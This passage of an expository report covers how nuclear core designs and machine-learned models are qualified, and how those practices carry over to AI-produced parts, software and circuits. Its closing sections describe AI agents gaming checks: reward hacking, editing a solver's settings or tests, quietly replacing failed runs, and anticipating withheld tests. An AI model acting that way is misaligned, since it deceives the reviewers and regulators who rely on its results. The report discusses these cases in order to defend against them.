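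In trial calculations, a constant amount of boron lost its effect over time. The bottom of the core used up its fuel faster, so power returned to the top. This matches the recovery late in Callaway's cycles. Keeping the offset constant required more and more boron.

A prediction like this quantifies a hazard that search scores used to omit, so that they can include it. A designer could then reject a pattern that concentrates too much boiling in its fresh fuel. But the linked system was an early version that ignored the crud's insulating effect, and Zhang and colleagues were still comparing it with a real cycle. Deposits also depend on corrosion and water chemistry, so no one could have predicted the leaking valves at Calvert Cliffs from the loading pattern alone.

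### The effort to drop startup tests

Utilities have a financial reason to shorten startup tests. Removing rod-strength measurements saves six to eight hours of an outage, according to Westinghouse's *Reload Physics Test Program Optimization*. Seurin and Shirvan estimate that an idle plant costs a million dollars a day, so the saving is roughly $250,000 to $330,000 per startup.

There is also a safety argument for dropping them. Westinghouse's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station STAR Program Implementation Report* (2013) points out that rod tests put the reactor in an abnormal state and require temporary changes to its control and protection systems. Operators rarely perform these procedures, which makes mistakes more likely. The Startup Test Activity Reduction (STAR) program therefore drops the zero-power measurements of rod strength and the temperature coefficient when a core meets conditions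 on its design, manufacture, refuelling, startup tests and control rod age.

To justify this, the program's developers listed 19 ways a built core could differ from its design, including misloaded fuel, crud and lost absorber. They rated how well each test or check would detect each problem and concluded that the shorter program was at least as effective overall. The NRC approved STAR in 2005 for a group of plants designed by Combustion Engineering. The NRC's *Notice of Availability of Model Application Concerning Technical Specification Improvement* (2007) then offered a standard application to other plants that wanted to adopt STAR.

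Westinghouse now sells several options:

| Method | Outage time | Generic NRC approval | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast measurement of each bank | 4–8 hours | Yes | More than 400 startups |
| Measurement before the reactor is critical | 1 hour or less | Yes | More than 50 startups |
| STAR | None | Yes | 8 US stations |
| Alternate Rod Worth Verification | None | No | Delivered to 2 utilities |

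The last option relies on statistics from more than 3,000 past bank measurements and on observations during refuelling. Westinghouse's *Alternate Rod Worth Verification (ARWV)* adds that a committee of the PWR owners' group endorsed the approach, and that a qualifying plant can postpone its first power map to 50 percent power. A typical plant can adopt the approach under 10 CFR 50.59, without an NRC licence amendment.

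The argument for keeping the tests is that past results come from earlier cores, and a new core may differ from them. ISO assumes that a new core falls within the plant's experience, and it advises reviewing the test program after major changes in enrichment, fuel design or burnable absorbers. It doesn't list a new search tool as a reason for review, although such a tool could introduce these changes or combine familiar fuel in new ways. Waterford 3 skipped the zero-power temperature test in 2008, in the same cycle that introduced 100 assemblies of a new design, but the coefficient that operators later measured near full power agreed with the prediction.

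A plant that drops a test also stops collecting the data from it. At Callaway, the case for a smaller allowance depended on four cycles of rod measurements, and a plant using STAR might not have such measurements.

The standards have loosened some test requirements and tightened others. ANS's *Reload Startup Physics Tests for Pressurized Water Reactors* (2005) removed the measurement of boron's effect on reactivity from the minimum program, but the 2011 edition required the power map to be taken earlier. The current ANS edition was published in 2019 and reaffirmed in 2024. ISO's *Reload startup physics tests for pressurized water reactors* (2022) has replaced its 2018 version.

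Robinson's experience partly supports both sides. The low-power tests did not reveal the peaking problem, but the power map did. The low-power tests may not be worth running on a familiar core, so dropping rod measurements for a near-repeat of an earlier core seems reasonable. Postponing the power map is harder to justify, especially for a pattern unlike the plant's previous ones.

### What measurement and calculation can each settle

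Measurement can reveal an error that every code shares, or a process that none of them includes, as long as the error or process affects something a detector can measure. Records from many searched cores could also reveal selection bias, though a single result like Waterford's 4.8 percent isn't enough to distinguish it from ordinary error.

Measurements of the built core come too late to guide the choice of loading pattern, and they can't cover accidents. Nobody measures the shutdown margin of a hot core with deposits on its fuel and its strongest control rod stuck outside. Callaway's operators could measure the shift in power and the boron in the coolant, but they needed a model to find out whether the reactor would still shut down safely.

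## Qualifying machine-learned codes and AI agents in nuclear analysis

Operators rely on models for whatever they can't measure, and some of those models are now machine-learned. AI agents, programs that use a language model to read files and run other software, have also begun to prepare analyses and write up the results. How much evidence is needed to qualify a machine-learned model or an agent depends mainly on whether a later step would catch its mistakes.

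| Use | What to qualify | What later checks can cover |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate ranks loading patterns during a search | Nothing about its accuracy, if an approved code recalculates every pattern that goes forward | Its errors in peaking, boron and cycle length |
| A learned model predicts a quantity behind a safety limit | Its data, error, range and host code, as for any approved model | Very little, because startup tests don't push fuel to the point of losing its cooling |
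| An agent prepares inputs or licensing text | The way people check its output, and the record of what it did | Mistakes that show up when a reviewer compares the output with the source documents |

As with ROSA's core model, which row applies depends on how people use the program. In Boyack and colleagues' study of a pipe break, a surrogate calculated the temperature that was compared with the safety limit, so its error belonged in the allowance. If the surrogate had only ranked designs for a search, a wrong temperature would just have wasted some time.

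### Surrogates that guide the search

Engineers train a surrogate on a simulator's results for a sample of patterns, then use it to estimate the rest much faster. Suppose the limit on a peaking factor is 1.45 and the surrogate's error has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the search discards every pattern with an estimate above 1.45, it will wrongly discard a pattern with a true value of 1.44 about 31 percent of the time. Raising the cutoff to 1.48 reduces that to 2 percent. More bad patterns get through, including 69 percent of those with a true value of 1.47, but checking with the full simulator eliminates them afterwards.

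The surrogate's error increases either fuel spending or computing time, and the designer can reduce one by accepting more of the other. The simulator's own errors remain either way, and a surrogate trained on the simulator's output learns them too, so agreement between the two is not evidence of how the reactor behaves.

Heo, So and colleagues (2022), in *Demonstration of the Plant Fuel Reload Process Optimization*, report that the AI method in Idaho National Laboratory's reload project significantly reduced the computing burden. In their demonstration, the optimizer filled 56 positions in a quarter of a core, choosing from five types of assembly. It maximized cycle length with no limit on peaking, and they call the problem unrealistic. They then analysed the chosen core with other codes, which is the right order. But because the problem had no peaking limit, it can't show how accurate a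 surrogate has to be near such a limit.

Vendors and the regulator have also taken up learned search tools. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a March 2025 talk by Westinghouse on ACE, its machine-learning tool for loading patterns. According to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*, NRC staff were developing their own such tool, BALTO, for boiling water reactors.

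### The critical heat flux benchmark

Critical heat flux (CHF), the heat flow at which steam blanketing begins, is the numerator of the DNB ratio, so a model that overestimates it makes a core look safer than it is. The standard general-purpose method is a 2006 lookup table that gives CHF for a tube's diameter and the water's pressure, flow and steam content.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency chose critical heat flux (CHF) for its first machine-learning benchmark. Participants trained models on the measurements behind the lookup table, which comprise 24,579 points from 59 sources, collected over 60 years in vertical, evenly heated tubes. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2025) presents preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Most were neural networks or tree-based models, which split the data into many small regions and fit each one. The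 NRC and the French regulator each entered a model.

The organizers held back 560 measurements from four other data sets, some of them deliberately outside the range of the training data.

| Data | Points | Errors of the best models, compared with the lookup table's |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | a third to a fifth |
| Blind, inside the training range | about 310 | a half to a third |
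| Blind, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | about half |
| Blind, flow above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | no comparison possible |

These ratios describe the best entries, not typical ones. The blind points inside the range are the fairest test, and the improvement there is still large. Outside the range, the models' errors grew significantly, as the organizers had expected, and neural networks did worst in wide tubes. Tree-based models seemed to extrapolate better, perhaps partly because an ordinary tree repeats its last value beyond the data. This prevents extreme errors but also keeps the tree from following a real trend.

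A second test used ten "slices", in which one quantity varied while the other four stayed fixed. A slice can reveal a curve that wiggles where the physics should be smooth, which an average error would hide. Le Corre and colleagues found no obvious overfitting in most models, even though most had more adjustable parameters than training points. But some models gave strangely constant results, and the models disagreed widely wherever data were missing, including in gaps inside the overall range that a check of each quantity's minimum and maximum would not detect.

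The benchmark has so far tested only tubes. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the next phase will cover uncertainty, explainability and transfer to other shapes. It will start with ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes, with entries due in September 2027, and then move on to fuel bundles.

### From tubes to fuel bundles

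In a fuel bundle, unlike a tube, water mixes between channels and spacer grids stir it. Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, tested whether models trained on tubes still work there. The six models were already part of CTF, a code that calculates flow in the channels between rods. Some are plain neural networks. The others are hybrids, in which a network learns to correct the lookup table or an older formula named after Bowring:

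$$\text{CHF} = \text{base prediction} + \text{learned correction}$$

Half of the models also use the heated length of the channel. Length helps predict CHF in tubes, but Le Corre and colleagues warn that it only correlates with CHF in the database and doesn't cause it.

Furlong and colleagues chose each network's structure from 1,000 trials without using 1,216 tube measurements, which they held out. They then tested the models on 4,863 bundle experiments from a 1982 collection. The table gives the average size of the error.

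| Method | Tubes | Bundles | Bundle predictions off by more than 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 20.0% | 28.6% | 45.7% |
| Table hybrid, with length | **8.3%** | 27.3% | 43.2% |
| Network alone, with length | 8.8% | **21.8%** | 32.0% |
| Bowring hybrid, with length | 9.8% | 30.4% | 41.3% |
| Table hybrid, without length | 12.7% | 22.6% | **29.1%** |
| Network alone, without length | 13.8% | 25.9% | 38.7% |
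| Bowring hybrid, without length | 14.7% | 39.1% | 56.7% |

The best model on tubes came fourth of the six on bundles, where it barely beat the lookup table. Both Bowring hybrids had lower average errors than the table on tubes but higher ones on bundles. A developer who relied on a properly conducted test with held-out tube data would therefore have chosen the wrong model for bundles.

Furlong and colleagues conclude that the models generally transferred well, which is fair for four of the six, but the remaining errors are large. The tube results probably also overstate the models' accuracy, because the team shuffled individual measurements before dividing them, instead of keeping each experiment's measurements together.

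The team measured how far the bundles lay from the training data, which few developers do. Two-thirds of the bundle conditions fell within the tube data's range for every input, but only 49 percent fell inside the region the tube data enclose when the inputs are considered jointly, and 36 percent when length was included. The typical bundle condition was 29 times as far from its nearest tube measurement as tube measurements were from one another.

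Diameter caused most of the gap. A third of the bundle conditions had diameters larger than the largest tube's. The term also has a different meaning for bundles, where it is a calculated measure of the space between rods rather than the width of a pipe. A range check can't detect that an input with the same name and units now describes something different.

*Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) shows how accurate models can be when their data match the channel's shape. It reports average errors of about 3 percent for four models built for ring-shaped channels, against 26 to 29 percent for three standard formulas. The test set was probably small, since all the published shares of large errors are multiples of 1/29.

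#### Turning the error into a limit

An average error isn't enough for a safety limit, because it counts overestimates and underestimates alike. On the bundles, all nine methods that Furlong and colleagues tested erred more often on the safe side, by underpredicting CHF. The table hybrid without length had the smallest bias and so the least of this accidental protection.

To set a limit on the DNB ratio, analysts divide each measured CHF by the prediction. If these ratios have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the limit is

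$$L = \frac{1}{m - K s}$$

where *K* is the same kind of statistical factor that Vepco and Duke used. With *K* = 1.7 and no bias, a spread of 10 percent gives a limit of 1.20, and a spread of 25 percent gives 1.74. At the second limit, the fuel could run at only 57 percent of its predicted CHF. This is why fuel vendors pay for tests of their own bundles. Beating a general-purpose table doesn't make a learned model competitive with a formula fitted to such tests, and Furlong and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

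The host code needs qualification along with the model. In one bundle, changing CTF's assumption about how strongly water mixes between channels moved the DNB ratio by more than 45 percent. The compilers of the 1982 data recommended a mixing value that made their own CHF formula fit best, so Furlong and colleagues used an independent value. They also excluded 72 cases in which CTF failed to reach a solution. Most of these were at low flow, where CTF failed in about a quarter of cases, so the results are weaker evidence for accidents in which flow drops.

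### Agents that run the codes

The review *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) reports that agents now write input files, run simulations and process results for reactor, shielding and medical physics. *AutoSAM* (2026) describes an agent for SAM, a code that calculates coolant flow and heat throughout a plant. The agent has seven tools for reading documents and for creating and checking the input. It reads design reports, diagrams, tables of material properties and spreadsheets, then builds an input file in two stages that an engineer can audit. The paper leaves to future work both systematic comparison with human-made models and validation procedures that a regulator could accept.

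*PHITSBench* (2026) tests AI-written inputs for a radiation transport code by running them. Running an input is a better test than checking whether the file looks right, but an input can run without error and still specify the wrong enrichment. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications* (2025), AI agents also built critical heat flux (CHF) models from the Nuclear Energy Agency's data, and the models were then evaluated on the agency's slice tests.

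In principle, people could check an agent's input as they would a junior engineer's instead of qualifying the agent, but some choices look harmless in the finished file. Heo and colleagues report an example from work they did by hand. Their simulation of a large pipe break stopped after about 43 seconds because the fuel tubes got too hot. They then reduced the friction between steam and water and assumed that the control rods shut the reactor down at the start. The run still failed with friction at half its normal value, but at a tenth it finished and the result met every acceptance criterion.

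Heo and colleagues say that experiments may support the lower value but that it needs more investigation. An agent told to get a calculation to finish could make the same change, and a reviewer would then have to spot one odd number among thousands. Reviewers therefore need the record of failed runs and altered settings as much as they need the final input. They also need it to check the statistics, because if an agent replaces failed runs with new ones without reporting it, the 59 runs behind a 95 percent bound are no longer a random sample, and the missing runs may be the ones with the worst results.

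Idaho National Laboratory's PROMETHEUS project would go much further. Its director told Congress in January 2026 that its reactor would be "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", as POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* reports. The laboratory plans to check its models against data from two small reactors on its site. The promised fivefold acceleration remains a goal.

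### AI-drafted licensing text

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had drafted part of a reactor licence application. The tool, Everstar's Gordian, converted a preliminary safety analysis of a generic gas-cooled reactor, written for the department's own approval process, into the sections that an NRC application would need. It produced the 208-page document in one day, a job that typically takes a team of people four to six weeks.

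An expert then reviewed the text for accuracy, consistency, missing information and style, and judged it high quality. The tool had also listed information that an NRC application would require but the source lacked, which may be its most useful function.

The demonstration tested translation from one regulatory format to another, not whether the underlying safety analysis was right, so an error in the source could carry over into the new document. The announcement gives no error rate, which is the most important measure for this kind of work. If each page makes 20 checkable statements and 1 percent are wrong, 208 pages contain about 42 errors, and a reader could find the document impressive without noticing most of them. The team was still developing a scoring scheme and a second agent to compare drafts with NRC guidance.

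Later checks are mostly enough for text like this, because a reviewer can trace each statement to its source. Operating limits are the exception because operators would act on a wrong one, so people should compare each limit with the approved calculation, however good the rest of the text looks.

In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) proposes that agents also handle exchanges between applicants and the NRC. His project analysed more than 1,200 documents and found that 95 percent of these exchanges raised nothing that would block approval. He estimates that a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale. In his conclusions he gives smaller savings, of 65 percent in time and up to 77 percent in labour, and does not reconcile the two sets of figures. The case for the proposal depends on how the agents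 handle the other 5 percent of exchanges. A system that sorted every routine question correctly but also classed a missing limit on local power as routine would save time but could let a safety problem go unexamined.

### Regulators' positions

The NRC looks at how licensees use AI in activities it already regulates, and doesn't regulate AI itself. An assessment published in October 2024 covered the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is "generally sufficient", but some areas need clarification.

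According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Southwest Research Institute, which did the work, found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted the gaps into eight categories. Many of the gaps concern tasks that the guides assume a person will do. One category, "special computations", covers calculations like those in this section. The institute considered the guidance on these calculations generally insufficient for evaluating AI methods. Most regulations leave the method of calculation open, but those on emergency core cooling and on the fracture toughness of metal call for models based on physics.

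A month earlier, the American, Canadian and British regulators had published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (Lee and White, 2024). It sorts AI systems by how independently they act and how serious a failure would be, but sets no requirements or guidance. An unnoticed error by an AI that helps design a safety system can do serious harm, but people have time to verify the output and need a robust process for doing so. If an AI controls a reactor, there may be no time to verify its output.

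Lee and White recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job and having conventional systems limit what the AI can output. They warn that people who come to trust a system may stop checking it. They state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance of safety for most AI systems.

An NRC working group then considered nine regulatory options, listed in Dennis (2025), *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. The group ranked both new regulations and the status quo among the less desirable options. It preferred to let each technical area choose the kind of guidance it needs, starting with the areas where AI use is most imminent. Dennis, an NRC data scientist, had earlier said that the rules were flexible enough but that proving explainability was "a little more nuanced", according to Nextgov's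 *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025).

Guidance has come slowly since then. In March 2026, NRC staff and two national laboratories discussed a draft report on a trial evaluation of AI; the project had earlier focused on monitoring equipment. The agency held a public workshop on 15 September about its own uses of AI and its progress on regulatory and technical questions. Its website now uses the term "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The NRC explains on its *Super Intelligence* page that the technologies are the same. In early November, the agency still described the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future work on specific applications.

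The NRC is adopting AI itself. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* includes using AI to help review applications for power increases and licence renewals. If an applicant's agent writes a document and the regulator's agent reviews it, the two may share blind spots, as agents did in the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

The existing approach works well for a learned model that no longer changes. The lookup table is a fit to data with little physics in it, and regulators have long dealt with such methods. Kaizer and colleagues wrote their tree of claims for this kind of model, and a reviewer who followed it could have rejected the Bowring hybrids without any rule about AI. Lee and White's statement about failure probabilities is too broad for such a model, because analysts can measure a frozen five-input network's error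 by comparing its predictions with experiments, as they do for a formula.

At the NRC's 2024 workshop, the nuclear industry's trade association asked for a flexible framework that wouldn't discourage innovation, according to Lamb. Industry participants also asked for "sandboxes" in which companies and the regulator could try out safety-related uses together.

The best argument for more guidance comes from Dennis, of the NRC staff, who observes that without it neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete. Existing documents don't specify, for instance, how close a network's inputs must stay to its training data, or whether retraining the network on new measurements makes it a different method. Retraining can improve average accuracy while making predictions worse in one region. The question about retraining will become more pressing if the NRC adopts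 its July 2026 proposal to let licensees change lower-risk models under their own approved programs.

Agents fit the existing rules less well. An approval covers a fixed version of a code, but a company that rents a language model may not control when the supplier changes it. Lee and White's doubts about testing apply fully, because an agent can accept almost any document as input. For now, the sensible course is to rely on an agent's work only after someone has checked it, and to approve the checking procedure instead of the agent, although this gives up some of the promised time savings.

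The working group was probably right to prefer guidance to new regulations, which seem premature while so few licensees have asked to rely on AI for a safety limit. The requirement for physics-based models of emergency cooling is harder to judge. It may exclude some accurate models, but the bundle results are a reason to keep it until developers can show how their models behave outside the training data.

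## Applying these practices to designs produced by AI systems

Conditions were unusually favourable when nuclear engineers developed their methods for qualifying core designs. A company that asks an AI system to design a machine part, a program or a circuit will usually have only some of these advantages, so it can copy some nuclear practices but has to change or abandon others.

### Conditions behind the nuclear approach

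Six conditions matter most:

- Physicists understand the main processes well. Most errors in a core simulator come from its approximations and its input.
- Utilities have decades of measurements, such as the thousands of readings behind Vepco's allowances.
- Each design resembles the last, because a reload mostly rearranges similar fuel.
- New designs are rare. With about 94 reactors that refuel every 18 to 24 months, the United States needs roughly 50 to 60 core designs a year.
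- A regulator has the staff to question methods and the power to act, as when the NRC cut Maine Yankee's permitted power.
- The search tool has no model of its checker. An annealing routine receives a score and can't find out which code the reviewers will use.

The table tests each practice against these conditions.

| Practice | What it depends on | Does it transfer? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
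| Freeze the evaluator and approve it for a stated use | Careful records | As it is | |
| Recalculate with other people, codes and data | A second evaluator with different errors | As it is | |
| Write down the requirements and check the final design against them | Experience of what goes wrong in similar designs | With changes | Someone must look for hazards that an unfamiliar design introduces |
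| Leave the search tool unapproved | A tool that can't influence its checker | With changes | The agent must have no access to the checker's files, tests or settings |
| Test the evaluator on benchmarks | Measurements of similar objects | With changes | The team may have to build and measure the objects first |
| Check each design against the validated range | A few numbers that describe every design | With changes | Free-form shapes need local measures, such as the thinnest member |
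| Measure every built core and watch it in service | A few large, heavily instrumented products | With changes | For mass products, the maker tests samples and releases them in stages |
| Derive an allowance from past errors | Many measurements from one family of designs | Fails for a new kind of design | The team must test the design itself until it has such measurements |
| Approve a method once, then let routine designs through | Stable methods, few designs and a regulator | Fails if the AI changes the method along with the design | Each change of method needs its own review |

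A structural part, a program and a circuit satisfy these conditions to very different degrees, mostly because their evaluators differ.

### A structural part: checkerboard patterns

Topology optimization determines where to put material in a part. The program divides the available space into thousands of small elements and gives each one a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then searches for the stiffest arrangement that uses a fixed amount of material, such as half of what would fill the space. The evaluator is a finite-element program, which calculates how far the corners of the elements move under load.

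Such programs can return parts with patches where solid and empty squares alternate, like a chessboard. A real patch of this kind would be useless, because the solid squares touch only at their corners and a single point can't carry a load. Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, traced the patterns to the evaluator, which greatly overestimates their stiffness.

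A short calculation shows how. Suppose that each square has sides of length *h* and four nodes, one at each corner, which it shares with its neighbours. Stretch the whole checkerboard evenly, so that every solid square is under a tension σ. Each solid square then pulls its corner nodes inwards with a force of σ*h*/2 per unit of thickness. Two solid squares meet at every node from opposite sides, so their pulls cancel and the node stays where it is. In the calculation, the solid squares carry their full stress and the empty ones carry none, which gives the patch half the stiffness of solid material:

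$$E_{\text{calculated}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(E + 0) = 0.5\,E$$

No real material that is half empty and equally stiff in every direction comes close to that figure.

| Arrangement with half the material | Stiffness compared with solid |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard, calculated with four-node elements | 0.50 |
| Theoretical maximum for a material equally stiff in all directions (two dimensions, Poisson's ratio of 1/3) | 0.25 |
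| Elements of density 0.5, if the program uses the cube of the density | 0.125 |
| Real checkerboard | 0 |

The cube in the third row is commonly used to discourage half-dense elements, which a factory can't make, but it also makes the checkerboard look four times as stiff as the even grey region it replaces. The search is working properly when it finds the arrangement that gains most from the evaluator's error. This is severe selection bias, because the error depends on the pattern and a longer search only makes the pattern more likely.

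The usual remedies for checkerboarding are elements with more nodes, or a filter that averages each element's density with those of its neighbours. A reviewer of a finished part can detect the problem by keeping the shape fixed and dividing every square into smaller elements. If the part contains a checkerboard, its calculated stiffness will keep falling as the elements shrink, instead of settling as it would for a sound part.

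The team must keep the shape fixed, because rerunning the whole optimization with smaller elements may simply produce a finer checkerboard. Even without checkerboards, the size of the elements can change the design, as Sigmund and Petersson explain in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*. They also describe a third problem, in which different settings of the search program produce different designs for the same task. The team therefore can't conclude that either design is bad just because two runs disagree, or that the first design was good just because a finer run produced a smooth-looking part.

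Engineers can recognize a checkerboard at a glance, but a machine-learned evaluator's errors may be harder to spot because they could favour shapes that look ordinary.

### Software: what a proof leaves out

Software doesn't need physical measurements if someone proves that it has a stated property. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a small program, the proof checker, can test mechanically. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI models are well suited to writing such proofs because the checker rejects any invalid step, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. This is the strictest form of the nuclear industry's division between search tool and evaluator, because nobody needs to trust the author of the proof.

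Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and in the process Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

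EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the conditions of the guarantee, which work much like a validated range.

| The proofs cover | They don't cover |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, through which test programs feed data to the libraries | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Every input smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers from a program that keeps running |
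| A single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget | Several threads that work at once |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Other processors, or mistakes in the model |

Under these conditions, the evidence is better than any test could provide. But a compression library that returned a file of zeros for every input could still pass, because returning zeros doesn't cause a crash. To rule that out, someone has to specify what the library should return. According to OpenNET, Claude also did this kind of work when it proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published description of that compression format.

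Most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Both projects work on compiled code, so their results don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The most common trap is accepting a proof that establishes almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of coding tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. Of those, 94.7 percent contained no statement of what the result should be, and only 1.9 percent referred to the separate specification. The remaining 3.4 percent may have stated something useful in another way, so the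 1.9 percent figure may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Vempaty and colleagues object to reporting the 99.1 percent as a measure of correctness, but they don't blame the original method, which tested its requirements while the program ran.

Even when a specification exists, it can be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the answer be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, which required every proof to refer to the specification, 11 to 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. *VERINA* (2025) describes the opposite mistake, in which an AI model wrote a specification that excluded a valid input, so a proof based on it would have guaranteed nothing for that input.

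Sometimes a proof covers only part of a system. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a bug in a program that produces cryptographic evidence of other programs' results. The program's developers had announced a project to verify all of its core processor components, and the work established strong properties, but only for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but places little confidence in a bare claim that a system is formally verified. That caution seems right unless the claim comes with the specification.

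People therefore have to review the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. For the messaging software Signal, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report 6.5 million lines of AI-written proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specification and processor model. Reviewers can leave the proof to the checker and concentrate on those 26,000 lines, about 0.4 percent of the text, but that is still the length of several novels. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to specify and how to model it. Testing is also still needed to find mistakes the specification doesn't cover, because programs can break the unwritten rules of their own design without triggering any of the failures that automated tools detect, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without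 general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains.

### A circuit: checking that a change keeps the function

When an AI system improves an existing circuit, the old circuit can serve as the specification. Chip designers describe what a circuit does in register-transfer level (RTL) code, and synthesis software turns this code into logic gates. *LongRTL* (2026) describes three AI agents that split a large design into pieces, rewrite them to save time, area and power, and put them back together. The new version must produce the same outputs as the old one.

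Suppose an agent finds the comparison *x* + 1 > *x* in a circuit and replaces it with "true", which saves an adder. The replacement is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but in a 32-bit circuit the largest number is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it gives 0. The two versions differ only for that input, and a million random tests would have about a 0.02 percent chance of including it.

An equivalence checker finds it by logic. It feeds the same input *x* to both circuits and combines their outputs *f<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>i</sub>* into a single signal:

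$$M(x) = \bigvee_i \bigl(f_i(x) \oplus g_i(x)\bigr)$$

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if two outputs differ, and ∨ gives 1 if any pair differs. A solver looks for an input that makes *M* equal to 1. It either returns one, which shows the engineer where the circuits disagree, or proves that none exists. For circuits with memory, the proof in *NotSoTiny* (2025) holds only up to a bounded number of steps, so a check of 100 steps would miss a counter that first goes wrong on step 1,000.

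The solver may also fail to finish, and an unfinished check is no evidence of equivalence. In that case, *RTLREX* (2026) has an AI agent suggest points inside the two circuits that should carry the same signal. The program proves each match separately and combines the proofs into a complete one. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false result. Developers have also trained models to predict whether two circuits are equivalent, but *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats these predictors as filters, because a statistical guess can't cover every input.

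Proving equivalence does not establish a circuit's speed, heat or power use. *CktFormalizer* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system reduced a circuit's area while its timing slack stayed at −0.37 nanoseconds, meaning that a signal arrived too late. Such a circuit could be logically correct and still fail on a real chip. A correct circuit may also be uncompetitive. In the examples that *FormalRTL* (2026) compares, the verified AI-written circuits were typically larger and slower than engineers' versions.

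An AI agent may also change the tools that process the design. *LLM-Assisted Co-Optimization of RTL and Synthesis Algorithms via Bottleneck Analysis* (2026) describes a system that rewrites both the circuit's code and the synthesis software that translates it into gates. Comparing the new code with the old would miss any fault introduced by the altered software, so a checker that the agent can't edit has to compare the final gates with the original code.

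### Designers that can anticipate their tests

An annealing routine benefits from an evaluator's error only if it reaches a pattern that the error favours by chance. Its random changes don't depend on what the reviewers plan to do. An AI agent can read the test plan, the reviewers' guidance and the reasons for its last rejection, and use them in its next proposal. If it has write access to the relevant files, it could also change the solver's settings or the test. AI agents do sometimes cheat to pass automated checks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents can start cheating after seeing a teammate do it.

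An honest agent can cause the same problem. If an engineer asks for the lightest bracket that passes 20 listed load cases, the agent may remove all the material that isn't needed to pass them. That bracket meets the request but may break under a load from a slightly different direction.

Withheld tests help because the agent can't tailor a design to them. Suppose a design breaks a limit in 5 percent of its permitted conditions. If the agent has seen a fixed list of tests, those conditions may all lie outside the list, and the tests will miss the failures. If an outsider instead draws 59 conditions at random after the team has frozen the design, the chance of finding at least one failure is 95 percent, by the same arithmetic as the 59-run rule for accident analysis.

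The team should withhold the test conditions but disclose all the requirements, because no designer can reliably meet an undisclosed limit. The team should draw the conditions at random from the whole range the design is claimed to handle, because an agent that knows the published standards could guess a hidden list that contained only standard cases.

Withheld tests also become less effective with reuse. Ten pass-or-fail results can distinguish among 1,024 possibilities, so an agent that receives a result after every attempt gradually learns the test. Each new attempt therefore needs fresh conditions, as with benchmarks. A memory that carries over between projects, or a log file in a shared folder, would reveal the answers just as effectively.

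These precautions work best for products that can't behave differently when tested. A bracket carries a load the same way on a test rig and in service, but software can detect a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars used such software to reduce emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, a practice US regulators exposed in 2015. For software and other adaptive products, inspectors need to examine the design and measure how the product performs in ordinary use.

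### What aviation and medicine add

NRC reviewers can assume that a reactor core deserves close attention, but a company with thousands of AI-produced designs has to decide how much evidence each one needs. Medical regulators have a practical way to decide this.

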